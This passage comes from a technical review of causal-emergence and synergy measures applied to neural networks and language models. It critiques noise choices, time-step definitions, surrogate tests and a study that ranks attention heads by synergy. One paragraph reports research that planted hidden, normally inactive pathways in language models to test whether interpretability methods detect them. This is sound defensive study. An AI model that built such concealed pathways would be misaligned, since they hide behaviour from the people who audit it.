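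For continuous linear systems, *An Exact Theory of Causal Emergence for Linear Stochastic Iteration Systems* (2024) sets each variable to a random value drawn uniformly between −L/2 and L/2, where the analyst chooses L. The method of Yang and colleagues has a similar free parameter. If the system's own noise is small, doubling L adds about 1 bit of EI per variable. With 100 micro-units and one macrovariable, that adds about 100 bits at the micro scale and 1 bit at the macro scale, so L alone can decide which scale has the higher EI. Dividing by the number of variables, as in *Neural Information Squeezer for Causal Emergence*, cancels this effect if both scales use the same L. But using the same L is also a choice, because a sum of 100 units has a range 100 times as wide as that of a single unit.

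ReLU units have no upper limit, so the peak in EI that Mattsson and colleagues report at a weight of 1 probably reflects the range of the bins. They do not state the range of the noise. If the noise runs from 0 to 1 and both units have eight bins over that range, with higher outputs counted in the top bin, then weights of 0.5, 1 and 2 give EIs of 2, 3 and 1.7 bits. If the receiving unit's bins cover 0 to 2 instead, the peak moves to a weight of 2.

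Residual-stream vectors are also unbounded, but most transformers rescale them to a standard length before they reach the attention heads and the MLP. Multiplying the noise by ten therefore doesn't change the outputs of the heads and the MLP. It does change the next residual-stream vector, because the block adds those outputs to the unscaled vector. With very large noise, the next vector is almost a copy of the noise, and EI mostly measures copying.

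The rescaled vectors lie on a sphere, where a uniform distribution does exist, but real vectors can occupy a tiny part of it. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) compared vectors that the language model Gemma 3 produced at the same position in different trials. Nine in ten pairs had a cosine similarity of roughly 0.997 or more, so they pointed within about 5 degrees of each other. Two random directions in 2,500 dimensions are almost perpendicular, with a cosine typically about 0.02 away from 0.

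### The case for noise and the case against

Mattsson and colleagues chose noise because they wanted to explain generalisation with a measure that stays the same when the data set changes. Independent noise also separates causes from correlates. If two units respond to the same feature, each carries information about whatever the other drives, and setting them independently removes this misleading correlation.

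Observation can also miss causal relations entirely. If each of eight states always leads to itself, EI is 3 bits, but a recording contains only the starting state, so the value computed from it is 0. Rosas and colleagues note that the two distributions can differ greatly in systems with several attractors (states in which a system settles), like this one.

*Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* illustrates the problems with both extremes using a plant that dies after a friend fails to water it. An analysis limited to what happened can't consider the case in which the friend waters it. An analysis that makes all possibilities equally likely treats the Queen of England as just as likely to water the plant, so the friend's failure is no more a cause of its death than hers. Comolatti and Hoel consider equal weighting reasonable once a model, such as a set of neuronal connections,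 contains only sensible events. In an artificial network, however, the list of connections restricts which units can affect each other, but not which combinations of activations are sensible.

The main argument against noise is that training adjusts the weights only through their effects on training inputs, so a layer's behaviour in other states is a by-product. If the threshold in the example moves from 0.5 to 0.1, the outputs on real data stay the same, but EI falls from 1 bit to 0.47. Defenders of noise can reply that the two versions would give different outputs for a future input of 0.3.

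The argument from generalisation is convincing for a network's first layer, but a hidden layer receives only what earlier layers send it. If two hidden units compute the same function, they take the same value for every image, however novel, whereas independent noise injected into the layer almost always gives them different values. The argument therefore supports noise at the network's input, which reaches the hidden layers through the learned weights, more strongly than noise injected into a hidden layer.

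States that no input can reach can still help establish which rule a component follows, even if they reveal little about what the network does with its inputs. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) tested more than thirty metrics on simulated systems with known correct explanations and deliberately broken ones. In a simulated gene network, one broken explanation reversed a causal rule. Tests that set the high-level states directly gave this explanation a higher error than tests that drew only states reachable from the input distribution.

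### Other distributions

Several other distributions fall between uniform noise and real data. We can compare them by adding a second unit that fires when its two inputs differ by more than 0.1. On real data, these inputs are always equal and spread evenly between 0.6 and 0.9. The values are in bits.

| Distribution of the inputs | Threshold unit | Difference unit |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise from 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.70 |
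| Independent draws from each input's observed values | 0 | 0.99 |
| All inputs together from another real example | 0 | 0 |
| Real states plus independent noise of up to ±0.1 | 0 | 0.81 |
| The distribution that maximises the information | 1 | 1 |

**Independent resampling** keeps each unit within its observed range, so no range has to be chosen for ReLU units, but it destroys the correlations between units. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that mixing coordinates from natural states is guaranteed to be safe only if every combination of the units' natural values is also natural. This condition fails for the difference unit, which never fires on real data but is given more information by resampling than by uniform noise.

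**Swapping in another input's activations** keeps the layer in a natural state if the swap covers the whole layer. The result is then ordinary mutual information on the data, which can't separate the effects of units that always vary together. Separating them requires combinations of activations that never occur naturally, so no distribution can do it using only states the network visits. In a language model, a swap at one token can also be inconsistent with the unchanged activations at other tokens.

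**Noise around real states** is a compromise between the two. For on/off units, Comolatti and Hoel use all states within a chosen number of flips of the actual one. With a limit of one flip, the states around 001 are 001, 101, 011 and 000. The experimenter also has to choose the width of the noise, which can determine the result. Reducing it from 0.1 to 0.05 lowers the value for the difference unit from 0.81 bits to 0. *Causal Geometry* (2020) ties EI to the interventions an experimenter can perform or model. This helps less with artificial networks, where an experimenter can set any activation to any value, so the purpose of the study has to limit which interventions count.

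Another option is to reweight the observed states. During training, Yang and colleagues give rare macro-states more weight and common ones less, so that all count as if they were equally likely. This method uses only observed states, so it can't show what happens in states that never occurred. A few rare examples can also dominate the estimate.

**Maximising the transmitted information** removes the arbitrary choice of weights, but a noiseless unit's maximum depends only on how many distinct outputs it can produce. The threshold unit would have 1 bit for any threshold between 0 and 1, so the measure would stay the same if training moved the threshold within that range. Maximising also rules out causal emergence in Hoel's sense, because no coarse description can have a higher capacity than the fine one.

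### Evidence from interpretability research

Interpretability researchers face the same problem when they change a model's activations to find out what they do. Grant and colleagues examined three common methods in language models. One adds the average difference between two conditions to the activations, another replaces the activations with an approximate reconstruction, and the third learns which directions to swap between runs. With all three, the altered states were further from the natural distribution than natural states were in a baseline comparison.

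Such a shift is harmless if later layers ignore it, but it can be misleading if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is silent in natural states. In a small circuit that Grant and colleagues built, adding the average difference between classes A and B changes the decision from B to A, as expected. But in one of the two test cases, the only active unit is one that never fires on natural examples of A. Noise that later layers ignore adds nothing to EI, while noise that activates a hidden pathway adds bits that can't be distinguished from the rest in the total.

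In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether researchers can detect such cases. They planted hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every benchmark prompt, so Liu and Chen could switch them off to see which of about 1.4 million interventions had depended on them. Distance to the nearest natural state was a poor guide to which successful interventions relied on a planted pathway. On a task about gendered pronouns, its AUROC was 0.21 to 0.46, where 0.5 is chance. The misleading interventions tended to be closer to natural states than the genuine ones.

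A better test restricted each later unit to its range in natural runs with the same output, then measured how much of the decision disappeared. Its AUROC was 0.82 or higher when the pathway pushed units outside their natural ranges. In the three larger models, AUROC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 when every unit stayed in range and only the combination was unnatural. This is a reason to be cautious about independent resampling, which creates that kind of state in the layer it changes.

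In unmodified models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful standard interventions depended on later units going out of range. The main exception was a search in Qwen2.5-7B that had to avoid the most obvious directions, where about 30 per cent of successes on a grammar task showed this dependence. The low rate elsewhere is reassuring for targeted interventions, but not for EI, because uniform noise moves a layer much further from its natural states. The test for this dependence also missed nearly all planted pathways that kept units in range.

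Optimisation makes the problem worse. Liu and Chen trained an intervention on the pronoun task in a model with planted pathways that were visible in single units. Between 81 and 100 per cent of the intervention's successes went mainly through those pathways. A search for the macrovariable with the highest EI could go wrong in the same way if the score includes off-manifold states.

The library *reward-lens* (2026), which analyses models that score other models' answers, still relies on distance. It flags a changed activation if its Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance from the average relative to natural variation, exceeds 2. Liu and Chen found this distance inconsistent, with AUROCs from 0.28 to 0.82. A fixed threshold is also unsuitable for long vectors. In 100 dimensions, samples from a normal distribution have a Mahalanobis distance of about 10, so a threshold of 2 would flag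 nearly all of them.

### What a study should report

A study that publishes an EI value should describe the noise fully: its shape, its range or variance, whether the units vary independently, and whether the noise enters before or after normalisation. If the range comes from observed activations, the study should also name the data set, because EI then depends on that data.

Repeating the calculation on real states, with the same bins and number of samples, shows how much the result depends on the intervention. If a trend during training appears under noise but not on real states, it supports a claim about what the layer could transmit rather than what it transmits in use.

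The study should also compare the distance between artificial and natural states with the distances among natural states. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* does this for three kinds of intervention. As a control, it also shows that changes of similar size at the next token had markedly different effects on the model's stated confidence, which is evidence against general disruption. The comparison needs exact values, because the paper reports cosines above 0.99 between changed and original vectors, and a cosine of 0.992 would fall outside the natural range of 0.997 to 1.

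Since distance can't rule out hidden pathways, researchers can also count how many later units leave their natural ranges, then repeat the measurement with those units held within them. Grant and colleagues also recommend testing interventions in several contexts, because a change that has no effect on one prompt can alter the output on another.

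## Choosing what counts as time

Ψ and ΦID both relate a system's present state to a later one. Brain recordings are already ordered in time, but in a neural network "later" can mean the next layer, the next token, the next step of a recurrent network or an agent's episode, or a later stage of training. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that time in a transformer can be interpreted in several ways, and they use generated tokens as the time steps.

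The measures are easiest to interpret when three conditions hold. First, the same variables recur at every step, so a macrovariable V is the same quantity at each step. Second, the state is complete, meaning that nothing outside it helps predict the next state, apart from new input or noise. Third, the process is stationary, meaning that the joint statistics of successive states do not change over time, so an analyst can pool many steps of one recording.

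### What determinism leaves for a macrovariable

After training, a network's complete state and next input determine its next state, so nothing computed from the complete state can improve a prediction that already uses both. A macrovariable can therefore be emergent in the sense of Rosas and colleagues only relative to individual parts of the network or to groups that leave some parts out.

Suppose four on/off units start in random states. At each step, unit 1 switches on if an odd number of units were on, and off otherwise. The other three switch off. The parity of the four units never changes, so it carries 1 bit about its own next value. At the first step, no group of one, two or three units carries any information about that value, so Ψ is 1 bit. All four units together carry the whole bit, so the parity is emergent relative to groups of up to three units but not relative to all four.

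From the second step on, unit 1 alone holds the parity and Ψ is 0. The rule is the same as before, but the distribution of states has changed. Pooling the steps would give a value of Ψ that depended on the length of the recording.

Under a deterministic rule, all uncertainty comes from the starting states or the inputs. Rosas and colleagues tested this case with the Game of Life, in which a fixed rule switches the cells of a grid on and off. They placed two moving patterns at random on a board of 225 cells, applied the rule 1,000 times, and used the types of pattern present as V. Ψ was 0.58, even though the starting board determined the final one. In a language model, the variation comes from the prompts and from random sampling of tokens. With a single prompt and no random sampling, the response is one fixed sequence, and the measures can only describe how activity varies along it.

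### From layer to layer

If time is depth, the complete state is the set of residual-stream vectors for all tokens at one depth, because attention brings in information from earlier tokens. The coordinates of the residual stream recur from layer to layer, but head 3 in layer 5 and head 3 in layer 6 have separate weights and share only a number, so ΦID has no natural "next state" for a head.

A single forward pass is not a stationary process, because every block has its own weights and so the rule changes at each step. The content of the vectors also changes, from a description of the current token to a prediction of the next one. Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, measured one such change in five language models with 160 million to 9 billion parameters. They calculated the autocorrelation of each layer's activations along a text, which is the similarity of the series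 to itself at a later point, and found that it rose roughly steadily with depth.

An analyst can avoid the problem by choosing one pair of layers and averaging over many inputs. The result then describes that one step, as layer-to-layer effective information does. Even so, the residual stream copies activations forward, which makes them strong predictors of their own next values. Suppose a block adds to each coordinate an independent update with a tenth of that coordinate's variance. Under the Gaussian formula, each coordinate carries 1.73 bits about its next value, although the block has only added noise.

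### From token to token

If time is counted in generated tokens, the same heads recur with the same weights at each step, which makes this choice more natural for ΦID. However, a list of head-output lengths at one token leaves out most of the model's state. To compute a head's output, the model compares a query vector from the current token with key vectors stored for all tokens so far, then takes a weighted average of their stored value vectors. The complete state is therefore the stored keys and values in every layer plus the latest token, or equivalently the whole text so far.

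The architecture also limits how a head can affect its own future activity. A head's output enters the residual stream after that layer has computed its keys and values, so only the keys and values in later layers can depend on it. The output can therefore affect the same head at the next token only by changing which token the model generates. If the model processes a fixed text, the output can't affect that head at later tokens at all. Persistent synergy between two heads in the same layer can still mean that their activity jointly predicts later activity, but much of that prediction may come from context that both heads share.

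A macrovariable can also look emergent when it merely depends on something missing from the list of parts. Rosas and colleagues faced this problem in recordings from 64 electrodes on a macaque's brain. The animal's wrist position was not a function of the electrode signals, so for V they used the position predicted from those signals. A study of whether a text's topic emerges from the activity of attention heads would need the same precaution.

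Activations along a text are not stationary either. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) found that the number of directions in which activations vary grew steadily with token position in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, and that the autocorrelation also depended on position. The vectors of the preceding 500 tokens accounted for up to 80 per cent of the variance of the current vector, whereas 500 random directions would account for about 12 per cent in Llama's 4,096 dimensions.

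Early tokens show the strongest trends. *Gemma Scope* (2024) is a collection of sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express activations as a small number of active features. For attention outputs in the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, the autoencoders' reconstruction error rose quickly over the first few tokens and levelled off only after about 100. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues give example prompts of one or two sentences, so their 100-token recordings cover much of this range. An analyst can plot the average length of head outputs at each position to check for a similar trend.

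### Recurrent networks, episodes and training

The measures fit recurrent networks best because a recurrent network updates the same hidden units with the same weights at every step, and those units plus the next input usually form a complete state. If the inputs are stationary, the activity often becomes stationary after a warm-up period. If the task consists of trials with a cue, a delay and a response, the analyst should compare the same moment across trials.

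When time means the steps of an agent's episode, the environment is part of the process being measured. In *The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis*, Pigozzi and Levin (2026) trained agents by reinforcement learning, in which rewards guide trial and error, and recorded a layer of 64 units at every step. Some agents had no memory, so their activations at one step could affect those at the next only through the agent's action and the environment's response. The dynamics measured in those agents therefore belong to the agent and its environment together. Early steps of an episode can also differ from later ones. In one of the six tasks, a simulated lunar lander starts in the air and should end on the ground.

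Rounds of a game can serve as time steps for several agents. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, had groups of ten language-model agents guess numbers that had to add up to a hidden target. The agents learned only whether the group's total was too high or too low. The guesses in one round are an incomplete state, because an agent can use feedback from all earlier rounds. Games ended when the group succeeded, so their lengths varied, and Riedl repeated the analysis with only the first 10 or 15 rounds to account for this.

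Training steps could count as time, with a state consisting of the weights, any memory that the training algorithm keeps, and the order of the data. That system is far from stationary, and each run provides only one trajectory. Urbina-Rodriguez et al. and Pigozzi and Levin instead measure emergence over tokens or episode steps at successive training checkpoints. Two quantities that drift during training will appear related, so Pigozzi and Levin removed time trends before testing whether emergence and reward moved together. They obtained comparable results without this step.

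| Reading of time | Complete state | Claims it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Layer to layer | All tokens' residual-stream vectors at one depth | How a particular block transforms or combines information, averaged over inputs |
| Token to token | The text so far | Whether units jointly predict later activity, but not whether they affect each other |
| Recurrent step | The network's memory and the next input | Whether the network's own dynamics sustain an emergent macrovariable |
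| Episode step | The network's memory and the environment | Whether the agent and its environment have emergent dynamics together |
| Training step, as an outer clock | Depends on the inner clock | When during training a property appears or disappears |

### Slow units and shared trends

Autocorrelation is a problem for ΦID because MMI turns persistence in separate units into spurious synergy, as in the earlier example of two units that never interact. If two such units are normally distributed, the spurious synergy is 0.42 bits when each unit's correlation with itself from one step to the next is 0.5, and 2.4 bits when it is 0.9.

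Trends have a similar effect even in units without memory. Suppose two units don't interact, and half of each unit's variance over a long recording comes from a trend with token position, while the other half is fresh noise at every token. If both units follow the same trend, the Gaussian formulas with MMI give 0.21 bits of persistent redundancy and 0.05 bits of persistent synergy. If one trend rises steadily while the other rises and then falls back symmetrically, the trends are uncorrelated, and the same formulas give 0.42 bits of persistent synergy and no persistent redundancy.

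Pooling recordings from different texts adds another slow component. Cagnetta and Acevedo found that autocorrelation in language models did not fall to zero at long distances, because each text has its own average activation. When they subtracted that average, the rise with depth became a curve with a rough plateau in the second half of the network. This routine preprocessing step can therefore change how layers compare.

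An untrained network is not a sufficient control for these effects. In a small transformer that Cagnetta and Acevedo trained on artificial sentences, autocorrelation was the same at every distance before training and began to vary with distance as the network learned. A synergy pattern that appears only after training could therefore still come from autocorrelation.

### Surrogates that keep the autocorrelation

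Riedl and Rosas ask authors to state which properties of the original data their surrogates preserve and which they destroy. The test works or fails depending on whether the surrogates preserve autocorrelation.

| Surrogate | Keeps | Destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled tokens | Each unit's distribution of values | All order in time |
| Circular shift of one unit | Each unit's autocorrelation, except where the ends join | The alignment between units, including shared trends |
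| Separate autoregressive models | The autocorrelation that the models capture | Links between units and, unless modelled, trends |
| Recordings swapped between prompts | Each unit's autocorrelation and trend with position | The effects of a shared text |

Shuffling tokens is too weak a test, because any unit whose activity changes slowly will pass it. Shuffling short blocks of tokens only partly fixes this. Blocks of two, for instance, keep only about half of the neighbouring pairs together, so blocks need to be much longer than the time over which a unit's activity persists.

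A circular shift moves one unit's recording by many steps and wraps the end around to the beginning. It works well for stationary recordings. If two units share a trend, however, the shift misaligns the trends and lowers the redundancy in the surrogate, so the real recording appears to contain a link. Subtracting the average value at each position before shifting avoids this. A recording of 100 tokens also allows few substantially different shifts.

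An autoregressive model predicts a unit's next value from its own past values. The analyst fits one to each unit separately and generates as many unlinked recordings as needed. If the model uses only the last value, its autocorrelation decays exponentially, but Cagnetta and Acevedo found much slower decay in deep layers. They measured whole activation vectors, and single heads may behave differently. The analyst should therefore check that the generated recordings reproduce the observed autocorrelation.

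Swapping prompts pairs one head's recording from one response with another head's recording from a different response. Both recordings start at the same position, so their trends stay aligned, which makes this the best of these tests for short responses. Synergy above this baseline depends on the two heads processing the same text, but it can arise even if each head responds to that text independently. Showing that one head affects another requires an intervention.

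Riedl combined several checks, including time shifts that preserved each agent's own dynamics, blocks of two rounds, the removal of time trends, and a baseline model with no synergy between agents. Against the block shuffles, only about 3.5 per cent of groups had a p-value for Ψ below 0.05, fewer than expected by chance. The evidence for emergence therefore rests on tests that combined all groups. These were highly significant, but they would also detect a small error in the baseline if it recurred in every group.

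Another check is to compare the emergence measure with autocorrelation directly. Pigozzi and Levin did this across training and found a significant correlation in at most 6 per cent of runs in any environment, about the rate expected by chance. This suggests that their measure did not simply track autocorrelation, but it does not show how much slow units contributed to the measure's absolute level.

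### The choice of lag

The lag is the number of steps between the two states. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues use a lag of one token. Riedl uses one round because agents who all correct their guesses in the same direction overshoot and swing back in the next round. Rosas and colleagues needed 1,000 steps in the Game of Life to compare the patterns before a collision with what remained afterwards. In the macaque data, Ψ was positive up to a lag of about 0.2 seconds. At longer lags, V and the single electrodes predicted almost equally well.

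Comparing lags helps separate a unit's short-term memory from slower trends. If a unit's correlation with its own later values decays exponentially and is 0.9 at a lag of one step, it is about 0.35 at ten steps. The spurious synergy between two such independent units falls from 2.4 bits at a lag of one to 0.19 bits at a lag of ten. Spurious synergy from position trends barely changes, as long as the lag is short compared with the recording. Synergy that stays high at long lags may therefore come from these trends rather than from lasting joint activity.

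Riedl and Rosas recommend stating the lag and reporting at least one alternative. If analysts try several lags and report the one with the most synergy, they must run the same search on the surrogates, because the highest of several noisy values is too high on average.

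## Mapping synergy and redundancy across a language model's layers

In January 2026, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues used ΦID to find which layers of a language model are most synergistic. Heads in the middle layers ranked higher for synergy, relative to redundancy, than heads near the input or output. They called the middle layers a synergistic core and the rest a redundant periphery. They then damaged the core, and trained it separately, to test how much it matters.

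### From head outputs to a rank

The measurement has five steps:

1. Give the model 60 short prompts, ten in each of six categories: grammar correction, parts of speech, arithmetic, common sense, creative and abstract thinking, and emotional understanding.
2. Generate 100 tokens in response to each prompt and record the length of every head's output at each token.
3. For each pair of heads, compute persistent synergy (Syn→Syn) and persistent redundancy (Red→Red) from one token to the next, and average over the prompts.
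4. Average each head's values over all the pairs it belongs to.
5. Rank the heads by synergy and again by redundancy, then subtract the second rank from the first.

A model with 16 layers of eight heads has 8,128 head pairs, so 60 prompts require nearly half a million decompositions. Steps 3 to 5 follow *A synergistic core for human brain evolution and cognition*, a 2022 brain study by Luppi, Mediano and colleagues.

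Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that one number per head is a simplification. Their formula also uses the head's output before the model multiplies it by the output matrix to get the head's contribution to the residual stream. That matrix can shrink some directions and stretch others, so a head with a long output vector may still contribute little.

In DeepSeek V2 Lite, a mixture-of-experts model, the units were experts. If an expert's activity is recorded as zero for tokens the router sends elsewhere, the recording mostly shows when the router chose that expert, and the synergy between two experts partly reflects the router's choices.

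### The layer profile and its growth

The average rank of each layer, plotted against depth, formed an inverted U in models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families. The experts of DeepSeek V2 Lite showed the same pattern. This agreement is informative because the models differ in size and training, and the ranking procedure does not favour the middle layers.

One simple artefact would produce the opposite pattern. If heads in neighbouring layers behave alike and redundancy falls with the distance between layers, the middle layers would appear the most redundant because they are closer on average to all the others.

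To check whether the architecture alone produces the profile, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues repeated the analysis on checkpoints from the training of the language model Pythia-1B. At the earliest checkpoints, the ranks showed no clear pattern across layers. The inverted U appeared gradually and then stabilised. The architecture was the same throughout, so training must have played a part.

However, the text changed along with the network. A barely trained model generates near-random tokens, while the final model generates sentences. Both the weights and the text affect how head activity varies. Running every checkpoint on the same text would separate their effects, but changes in autocorrelation during training would remain a possible cause.

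### Ranks and amounts

A high rank difference does not mean that a head has more synergy than redundancy, as Luppi and colleagues warn about their own measure. A made-up model with three heads shows why. The amounts are in bits.

| Head | Synergy | Redundancy | Synergy rank − redundancy rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.03 | 0.10 | 3 − 1 = 2 |
| B | 0.02 | 0.20 | 2 − 2 = 0 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.30 | 1 − 3 = −2 |

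Head A counts as the most synergistic, although its redundancy is more than three times its synergy. The differences always add up to zero, so every model has some "synergistic" and some "redundant" heads unless all the differences are zero. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also rescale each model's layer averages to run from 0 to 1, which makes small differences between layers look as large as big ones.

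The profile therefore supports a claim about where synergy is relatively high, but not the paper's statement that synergistic processing dominates the middle layers. It also can't show whether total synergy grew during Pythia's training. Plotting the two averages in bits for each layer would answer both questions.

### The redundancy function and the missing surrogates

The methods section gives the formula for I_min, but the calculation probably used MMI. Riedl and Rosas describe it as using MMI, and Rosas is an author of both papers. The formula for I_min also sums over discrete outcomes, whereas vector lengths are continuous. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues used a published ΦID library from Imperial Mind Lab, whose main function, *phyid.calculate.calc_PhiID*, is documented as using a Gaussian estimator and MMI by default. They may have changed these defaults, so the paper should state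 both settings.

The choice matters because MMI can't distinguish integrated systems from disconnected ones that are autocorrelated, as Varley showed in *Considering dynamical synergy and integrated information* (2024). The synergy ranking could therefore partly reflect how slowly heads vary. This wouldn't obviously explain why the last layers rank low, since Cagnetta and Acevedo found that the autocorrelation of whole activation vectors rises with depth. But the lengths of head outputs may behave differently, and the final rank also depends on redundancy.

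Surrogate data could settle the matter, but Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues report none, and their appendix contains only the prompts. In their brain study, Luppi and colleagues used three kinds. They shuffled the matrix of synergy values, replaced the synergy ranks with random numbers that had the same correlation with the redundancy ranks, and randomised the phases of each region's signal, which preserves how slowly the signal varies but removes its correlations with other signals. None of the three reproduced the links they had found between the ranking and the organisation of the cortex. Phase randomisation would be the most useful of the three for language models.

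### Removing and disturbing heads

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues next switched off heads one after another, starting with the most synergistic, and compared the effect with that of removing heads in random order. At each token they calculated the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the next-token probabilities of the original model, p, and the damaged one, q:

D = Σ p(x) log[p(x)/q(x)].

If the original model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the damaged model gives each 0.5, the divergence is 0.53 bits. Both models received the text the original generated, so early differences could not accumulate. In all four models tested, removing the synergistic heads or experts first had a larger effect on the predictions than removing heads or experts in random order did, averaged over five orders.

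In a second test, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the weights of the 25 per cent most synergistic heads, the most redundant heads or a random selection, then measured accuracy on MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems. Accuracy fell most when the noise was in the synergistic heads and least when it was in the redundant ones. This adds to the first result because KL divergence measures any change in behaviour, while a fall in accuracy shows that the change was harmful.

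Both tests show that the ranking picks out heads that matter, but neither shows that they matter because they are synergistic. The synergistic heads are mostly in the middle layers, so removing them leaves those layers with few working heads, while random removal spreads the damage over the whole network. Any score that is highest in the middle layers would select similar heads. Separating the effect of synergy from that of layer would require removing the same number of random heads from each layer, and the study has no such control.

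*Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) used a control of this kind. It tested whether 130 heads that respond to repetition build a model's representation of concepts, and compared them with 130 other heads matched by layer. The matching was imperfect, because 103 of the control heads had to come from a nearby layer, a median of three layers away. For synergy, a simpler option is to split each layer's heads into a more synergistic half and a less synergistic half, and remove one half at a time. This keeps depth constant, so any remaining difference must come from something about the heads other than their depth.

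The small effect of disturbing redundant heads is also hard to interpret. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues attribute it to robustness, since losing one copy of some information does little harm if other copies survive. But they disturbed a quarter of all heads at once, choosing those that share the most information with other heads. If those heads were each other's copies, the damage should have been substantial. Either enough copies survived elsewhere, for example in the MLPs, or the shared information mattered little for solving the problems.

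### Training half of the heads

If synergistic heads are important for reasoning, training only those heads might improve a model more than training others. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B by training only the more synergistic half of its heads, the more redundant half, or a random half. They ran each version five times and measured accuracy on MATH.

One set of runs used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates worked solutions from the OpenMathInstruct-2 data set. The three choices did not differ significantly. The other set used reinforcement learning on the MATH training problems, with 5,000 steps and eight attempts sampled at each step, and there the synergistic half did best. Its advantage was about 1.4 over the random half and about 5.0 over the redundant half, measured as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two means divided by the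 spread between runs, with a correction for small samples.

The comparison with the redundant half can't show whether training synergistic heads is especially helpful or training redundant heads is especially unhelpful. The comparison with the random half is more relevant, but its evidence is much weaker. With five runs per group, a g of 1.4 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.04 in an ordinary t-test, before correcting for multiple comparisons.

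Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues' choice of checkpoints adds to the uncertainty. For each reinforcement learning run, they used MATH both to choose the best of the checkpoints evaluated between steps 2,500 and 5,000 and to measure the final score. (A figure caption refers to five evaluations but lists six.) The highest of six equally good but noisy scores is on average 1.27 standard deviations too high, so this procedure favours whichever condition has noisier scores. It also reduces the spread of reported scores, by about a third if runs differ only by noise, which would raise g because g divides by that spread. Reporting the last checkpoint of every run, or choosing checkpoints on separate problems, would avoid both effects.

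Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues explain the contrast between the two training methods by citing earlier findings that reinforcement learning promotes generalisation while supervised training promotes memorisation. But the two experiments also used different training data. A direct test is needed to show that their results differ, because one being significant and the other not doesn't establish a difference. The reinforcement learning runs used problems from the same benchmark for training and testing, so they don't show transfer to a new kind of task. Like the ablations, the training experiments also lack a layer-matched control, so training the heads of the middle layers regardless of their ranks might work equally well.

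Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues measured accuracy after training but did not recompute synergy. Their experiment therefore did not test whether reinforcement learning increases synergy more than supervised fine-tuning does, though some later accounts, including *Consciousness as Uncommon Self-Knowledge* (2026), report this as a finding of the study.

### The comparison with the brain

Luppi and colleagues analysed brain scans of 100 people at rest, dividing each brain into 232 regions. Redundancy ranked relatively high in regions for vision and movement, and synergy in the default mode and fronto-parietal networks, which are involved in memory, social understanding and cognitive control. In scans of ten macaques, synergy made up a smaller share of the total information than in humans, while the share of redundancy was the same.

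Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues compare the model's early layers to sensory areas of the brain, its middle layers to association areas and its late layers to motor areas. At this coarse level the two systems are similar, since both rank as more redundant near their inputs and outputs. However, both studies used the same measures and ranking, so a bias in the method could produce similar patterns in both. Only the brain study used surrogates to look for such a bias. In that study, Luppi and colleagues also obtained comparable results after reducing each signal to two values, high and low, so the brain findings do not depend entirely on the Gaussian assumption.

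The second parallel concerns two networks, one built from synergy and one from redundancy, in which each unit is a node and each pair's value is the strength of the link between them. In both brains and language models, the synergy network had higher global efficiency, which measures how short the paths between nodes are when strong links count as short. The redundancy network had higher modularity, meaning it divided more clearly into groups.

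Global efficiency depends on the strength of the links as well as their arrangement, and doubling the strength of every link doubles it. Luppi and colleagues attribute the higher efficiency in brains to the strength of the synergistic links. If Syn→Syn is larger than Red→Red in most pairs of heads, the synergy network will be more efficient even if the two networks have the same layout. The comparison therefore requires scaling the links in both networks to the same average strength. Modularity does not require this scaling, because it stays the same when all links grow by the same factor.

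### Middle layers that can be removed

The idea that a model's middle layers form an essential core conflicts with research on pruning, which removes parts of a model to make it smaller or faster. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues discuss several examples. In ShortGPT, Men and colleagues found more redundancy among layers than expected. Lawson and Aitchison trained models to skip middle layers, and Sun and colleagues found that middle layers share a representation space, which makes it possible to remove some of them. Other work supports the idea. Skean and colleagues found richer representations in intermediate layers than at the ends, and Uselis and Oh found intermediate layers useful for generalising to unfamiliar data.

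Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues reply that pruning studies may have used tasks that require little integration of information. Middle layers would then be necessary only for difficult tasks. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that gives this some support. Skipping or merging layers has a limited effect on many tasks, but a larger effect on GSM8K and MATH, two benchmarks of multi-step mathematics.

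The ablation data could test the reply. The 60 prompts range from correcting "He go to school every day" to inventing a sport for Mars, and the paper lists their categories in order of increasing cognitive complexity. If the reply is right, removing synergistic heads should have only slightly more effect than removing random heads on grammar prompts, but a much greater effect on complex prompts. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues do not report the divergence by category.

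Part of the conflict may also come from the meaning of "redundant". In pruning research, a layer is redundant if the model performs well without it. In ΦID, two heads are redundant if each carries the same information about their future activity. A layer that changes its input only slightly can be removable whether or not its heads share information. The interventions also differ. Removing a few whole layers leaves the other layers intact, so they can compensate, while removing the most synergistic quarter of all heads weakens many layers at once but leaves their MLPs in place.

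### A replication with the same method

Zhang and colleagues, a separate group, repeated the measurement on five models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 families. They used the lengths of head outputs, a lag of one token, Gaussian formulas and MMI, but recorded responses of up to 2,048 tokens to ten GSM8K questions. They ordered the heads by synergy minus redundancy, using the values themselves rather than their ranks.

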